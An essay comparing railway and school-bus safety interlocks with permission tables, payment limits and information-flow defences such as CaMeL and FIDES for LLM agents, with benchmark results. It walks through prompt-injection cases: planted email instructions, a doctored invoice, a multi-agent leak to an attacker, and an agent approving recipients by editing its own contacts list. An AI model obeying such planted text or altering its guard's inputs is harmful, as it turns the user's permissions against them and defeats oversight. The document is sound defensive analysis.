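In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software on just over 3,000 cars because the cars could drive past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing and a stop sign extended from the side. American drivers must stop for these buses because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 violations since the start of the school year, several of them after Waymo updated the software to fix the problem.

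An outside signal could have supplied a missing fact only if the car lacked one. In an earlier case in Atlanta, Waymo said that its car was pulling out of a driveway that the bus partly blocked, and that the lights and stop sign were out of its view. A radio on the bus that broadcast "stop sign extended" would have supplied the missing information. The switch that extends the sign could trigger the message without a trained model.

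If a car drives past a stopped school bus whose lights are in plain view, its software may have detected the lights but responded wrongly. Sending the same information by radio would then help only if it went to a hand-coded safeguard that kept the brakes on until the bus's stop sign folded back.

Such a guard would also need data on which side of the road the bus is on. On a divided highway, most states let oncoming traffic continue past the bus, and a car that stopped there unnecessarily could cause a crash. The map could show whether the road is divided, since central barriers rarely change.

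The larger difficulty is that a car receiving no radio signal could not assume there was no school bus nearby. The United States has nearly half a million school buses, and almost all of them would need working radios before the lack of a signal meant anything. Cameras would remain the main protection, and the radio could make the car stop but never cancel a stop.

The Austin district proposed a cruder measure, asking Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo declined. The rule requires only a clock and the school timetable, so it would have worked with the faulty software still installed. It would also have taken the cars out of service for several hours each school day. That is a lot of lost service for one hazard, though it is easier to justify for the few weeks it takes to establish that a repair has worked.

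### What railways have that roads lack

The table sets out how quickly the facts in these examples change and who could be held to them.

| Fact | How fast it changes | Who answers for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Height of the ground | Over years, apart from new structures | The survey's publisher, and whoever loads the data |
| Closed or one-way taxiways | Within hours | The airport |
| Position of another aircraft | Every second | The other aircraft's operator |
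| Speed limit | Over years, or overnight for roadworks | The road authority, then the map supplier and carmaker |
| Colour of a traffic light | Every few seconds | The authority that runs the junction |
| Stop sign on a school bus | Within a second | The bus driver and the school district |
| A pedestrian's next step | Within a second | Nobody |

Outside data can be accurate even for things that change quickly. A traffic light changes faster than almost anything on a railway, and its controller can still report its state correctly. The bigger obstacles arise when nobody is responsible for reporting a fact, or when the people responsible have no equipment to send it.

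Railways avoid this problem through three arrangements that have little to do with electronics. Trains have the track to themselves, except at level crossings and when people trespass. One authority approves every movement, so a train without permission stays where it is. And the signalling detects every train, even one whose radio has failed, because the detection equipment is on the track rather than on the train.

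Controlled airspace has the second of these and part of the third, which is why transponders work as well as they do there. An ordinary street has none of them. Anyone may pull out of a driveway without asking permission, and a cyclist has no transponder. Even if a city fitted radios to all its buses and traffic lights, it could not issue a car an authority to proceed, because no one could promise that the next 50 metres would stay clear.

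Operators can recreate some of these conditions by giving automated vehicles dedicated roads, as some mines and ports do. On public streets, outside data can cap a car's speed, hold it at a red light and keep it out of a closed area. But the car still depends on its sensors and trained models to stop for a child who runs into the road.

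## Permissions and data-flow rules for software agents

A software agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions for tasks such as sending mail, moving money and running code. The model reads the conversation so far and requests a tool call. A conventional program then makes the call and adds the result to the conversation, so nearly everything the agent does passes through that program first. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that this program controls whether a requested call goes ahead. A guard can therefore stand between the request and the action, as an interlocking stands between the signaller and the points.

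### Permissions held outside the model

The simplest guard is a permission table, which lists the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. For example, an agent might be able to read every folder but write to only one. A credential, such as an access key, grants its permissions to whoever holds it. If the key expires after an hour, a stolen copy stops working within the hour, much as a timer removes a section from a train's movement authority. A transaction limit caps the amount of each payment or the total for a day. A conventional program can store and check all of these without a trained model.

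Stripe's shared payment token is probably the closest payment equivalent to a railway movement authority. It lets one named seller charge a buyer's payment method without seeing the card number. According to Stripe's *Shared payment tokens*, the agent's side sets the token's maximum amount and expiry time. The spending limit comes from outside the model if ordinary code copies the amount from an order the buyer has confirmed, but if the model fills in the amount, it is authorizing its own spending.

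Rules like these need not interrupt much ordinary work. *LivePI* (2026) describes a defence that includes seven custom rules for risks involving crypto wallets, firewalls, private data and email. In a set of routine tasks with 899 tool calls, the defence sent eight calls for review and blocked one. These tasks included no attacks, so the result doesn't measure how well the defence protects the agent.

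### Prompt injection

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails, from a stranger, includes an instruction to forward the user's mail to an outside address. If the agent follows it, the stranger has taken control of an agent with the user's permissions. Hiding instructions in data that an agent reads is called prompt injection.

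Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of the emails as one stream of text. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) notes that the model has no structural way to keep them apart. A source of facts can therefore also make requests, which is the reverse of the problem at Hull Paragon, where the person making requests could also supply a false fact.

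Developers can train models to ignore planted instructions, and newer models resist the standard attacks well. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that a common type of attack succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. But those attacks came from a fixed benchmark. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which made the attacks easier.

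A rate of 0.5% would be respectable for random faults, but Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### CaMeL

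CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, limits the effects of planted text even if a model obeys it. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split the work between two language models. A privileged model makes the plan and never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

In one of the CaMeL team's examples, the user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and explains that his address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the mechanism, which would work like this here:

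1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program: find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document, send it.
2. A conventional interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. The quarantined model extracts the name and address from the notes and returns them as values.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags.
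5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

An instruction planted in the notes can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the notes. It could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and Willison's original proposal had no defence against that. CaMeL tags the address as coming from the notes. A policy can then block sending anything to an address from an untrusted source unless the user approves it.

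The interpreter can apply this rule without analysing the content of the notes. It can tag the address with its source because it handled every step, so the tag comes from a non-learned channel even though a model extracted the address.

The tags protect the user much less against the planner itself than against outsiders. In Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, a value that the planner writes directly into the program counts as trusted. If a badly trained planner invented an address, a rule requiring a trusted recipient would let it through, whereas a fixed list of permitted addresses would block it.

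### Results and costs

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, with attacks planted in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL originally stopped nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a task completion rate of 67%, which the CaMeL team later revised.

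In a later rerun, the policies reduced task completion much more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models. It completed 67% of tasks with one model and 71% with the other when its policies were off, but 37.5% with either when they were on. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished.

Much of the protection came from fixing the plan. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, an ordinary plan for the user's task would never contain the call the attacker needed. In one exception, the task was to follow a file's instructions exactly, and the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained. Although the plan was fixed, the file could determine what the program did, and an attack succeeded when the policies were off.

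Fixing the plan in advance makes tasks harder to complete, because the program must already cover everything it will find. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect on industrial maintenance tasks, with no data policies in force. CaMeL cut the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest. The loss seems to be smaller for models that plan better.

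CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection, as its developers acknowledge. Someone has to write and maintain its policies, and users who receive too many approval requests may start approving everything, much as needless stops led train crews to bypass their train protection. Tallam and Miller suggest letting agents read public data freely and reserving the strictest approval for irreversible actions, such as bank transfers.

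The interpreter can also have faults. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL tags a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged. Suppose a program sets "rich" to true, changes it to false if the bank balance is low, and sends an email if it is still true. When the balance is high, the variable never changes and is never tagged, so the email goes out and reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues' own interpreter has a machine-checked proof that rules out this kind of leak.

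### Labels without a fixed plan

FIDES, a Microsoft design described by Costa and colleagues, lets the model plan one step at a time. Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources. If Ann, Bea and Carl may read one file and Bea, Carl and Dan may read another, only Bea and Carl may read a summary of both.

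Once the planner reads untrusted text, everything it does afterwards is suspect. FIDES therefore stores the text under a variable name and shows the planner only the name, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading the text. A conventional check then applies two main rules: an action with real consequences must come from a trusted context, and data may go only to people entitled to read it.

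Sometimes the next step depends on what the text contains, such as whether an email proposes a meeting. FIDES can ask an isolated model, which must answer yes or no. An attacker may be able to flip the answer, but can't fit a new instruction into it. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) defends the general approach of having the system narrow the choice even where a model or a person still has to make a judgement.

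The table gives the AgentDojo tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them. These tests didn't use the yes-or-no feature.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Under attack, the basic agent let through 152 genuine injections without the rules. With the rules on, neither it nor FIDES let any through. FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under the same rules, averaged over the four settings, and the gap doubled with a stronger model. But half the tasks still failed, whereas an unguarded agent would have failed about one in six.

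### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Designs that plan early look better on AgentDojo than they should, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks from shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require such a change. Each task also includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a notice on a checkout page that the customer must log in first, so an agent that ignores every outside instruction can't finish.

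They tested ten defences. The table gives a selection of the results with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 63% | 31% |
| A trained filter for suspicious text (ProtectAI) | 0% | 1% |
| A plan with a validator that can allow changes (DRIFT) | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

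CaMeL scored zero on the same two measures with all four models in the main comparison. It resembles an interlocking whose signal is permanently red. Engineers could prove such a system safe, but no train could pass it. Li and colleagues conclude that almost none of the defences is ready for practical use.

The zero is less informative about CaMeL's value for routine work, because every task was of a type that a fixed plan can't handle. The work of a firm that pays the same kinds of bill every week is closer to AgentDojo's tasks. The low attack rates also call for caution, because Li and colleagues used a generic attack that they acknowledge is weak against the latest models.

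The measured success rate of attacks also depends on how they are scored. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* scored the same set of runs in two ways. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time if any use of the targeted tool counted, but only 1.2% if the arguments also had to match the attacker's goal.

### A payment agent with a payee list

Suppose a building firm has an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. The bank holds a list of 40 approved accounts and accepts payments of up to €2,000 each and €6,000 a week in total. Only the owner can change these settings, using a login that the agent doesn't have.

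| Request | Approved account? | Within the limits? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €1,900 to the joiner for doors that arrived | Yes | Yes | Paid |
| €1,900 to a "new account" given in a doctored invoice | No | Yes | Blocked |
| €19,000 to the joiner, after a misread decimal point | Yes | No | Blocked |
| €1,900 to the joiner for doors that never arrived | Yes | Yes | Paid |

However badly the model behaves, the agent can send at most €6,000 a week from this account, and only to firms the owner has approved.

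A counter outside the agent must track the weekly total. A CaMeL policy examines one call at a time, so a rule about single payments would allow fifty payments of €1,900. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs, using the same kind of model checking that engineers apply to interlockings. This check can establish that an approval always comes before a given action. Rules that depend on actual amounts can only be checked when the program runs.

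The payment for the missing doors passes because the bank can't distinguish it from the honest one. The rule checks who receives the money and how much, but not whether the firm owes it. The owner could add a conventional program that rejects any invoice without a matching entry in a delivery record kept by warehouse staff. This would block the fourth request, but it would still allow payment for doors that arrived but that the firm never needed.

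Data-flow rules have the same limitation. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example rules forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. This rule would block payment of the doctored invoice, but also of every legitimate invoice whose amount the agent had to read from the document.

Garby and colleagues let their agent's planner make exceptions by approving a particular use of untrusted data before it has read any. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on. Only two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models went wrong. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request.

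No tag could reveal the fraud, because the user had asked the agent to take its instructions from that file. Forbidding the exception would block the attack, but it would also block the honest version of the task. A list of approved payees would work better here, as long as the attacker's account wasn't on it. The exceptions also weaken the guard because a learned planner grants them, so they are only as reliable as the planner.

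Free text is even harder to check. An agent might email the right customer from the right account but promise a refund that the firm doesn't owe, and every field that a rule can check would still be correct. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) leaves open how its defence could check the meaning of such text or check for effects hidden behind a valid request.

### Where the comparison with rail breaks down

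A train can't leave the rails to avoid a red signal, but an agent has no physical track. The bank's limits bind it only if it has no other way to pay, such as a company card number in an old email. Other software has to isolate the agent from such alternatives. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, describes a failure of agent isolation in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026.

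An agent can often also write to the data that its guard reads. Suppose a rule allows mail to anyone in the user's contacts, and the agent's job includes keeping the contacts up to date. The agent can then approve a recipient by adding them to the contacts. As with sand on a track circuit, the policy is changing its own guard's inputs. The firm in the example avoids this by keeping the payee list at the bank.

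The problem is harder to spot when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction from an attacker. The first agent fetched the data and the coordinating agent had it summarised, and neither deviated from its plan. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

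Each guard worked as designed, but the tag was lost between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending instructions and data separately and keeping the tags attached. Across five models, attacks on their multi-agent benchmark succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and never with the new protocol.

Software agents differ from trains most in the range of actions they can take. A train's driving system mainly controls power and brakes, so a limit on speed and distance covers most of the ways it could cause a collision. A payment tool is similarly narrow, with a recipient and an amount to check. But a tool that runs any command on a computer can delete files, send data or install another program, so a table that permits "run command" permits them all.

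Designers can limit what an agent can do by replacing a general tool with specific ones. On the web, that requires a list of what each site lets a visitor do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* reports that approved site maps let its guard distinguish operations on the same site, which a rule about whole sites can't do. A guard could then let an agent read a shop's order page without letting it place an order. It is still unclear whether websites will provide such lists in a form that a guard can use.
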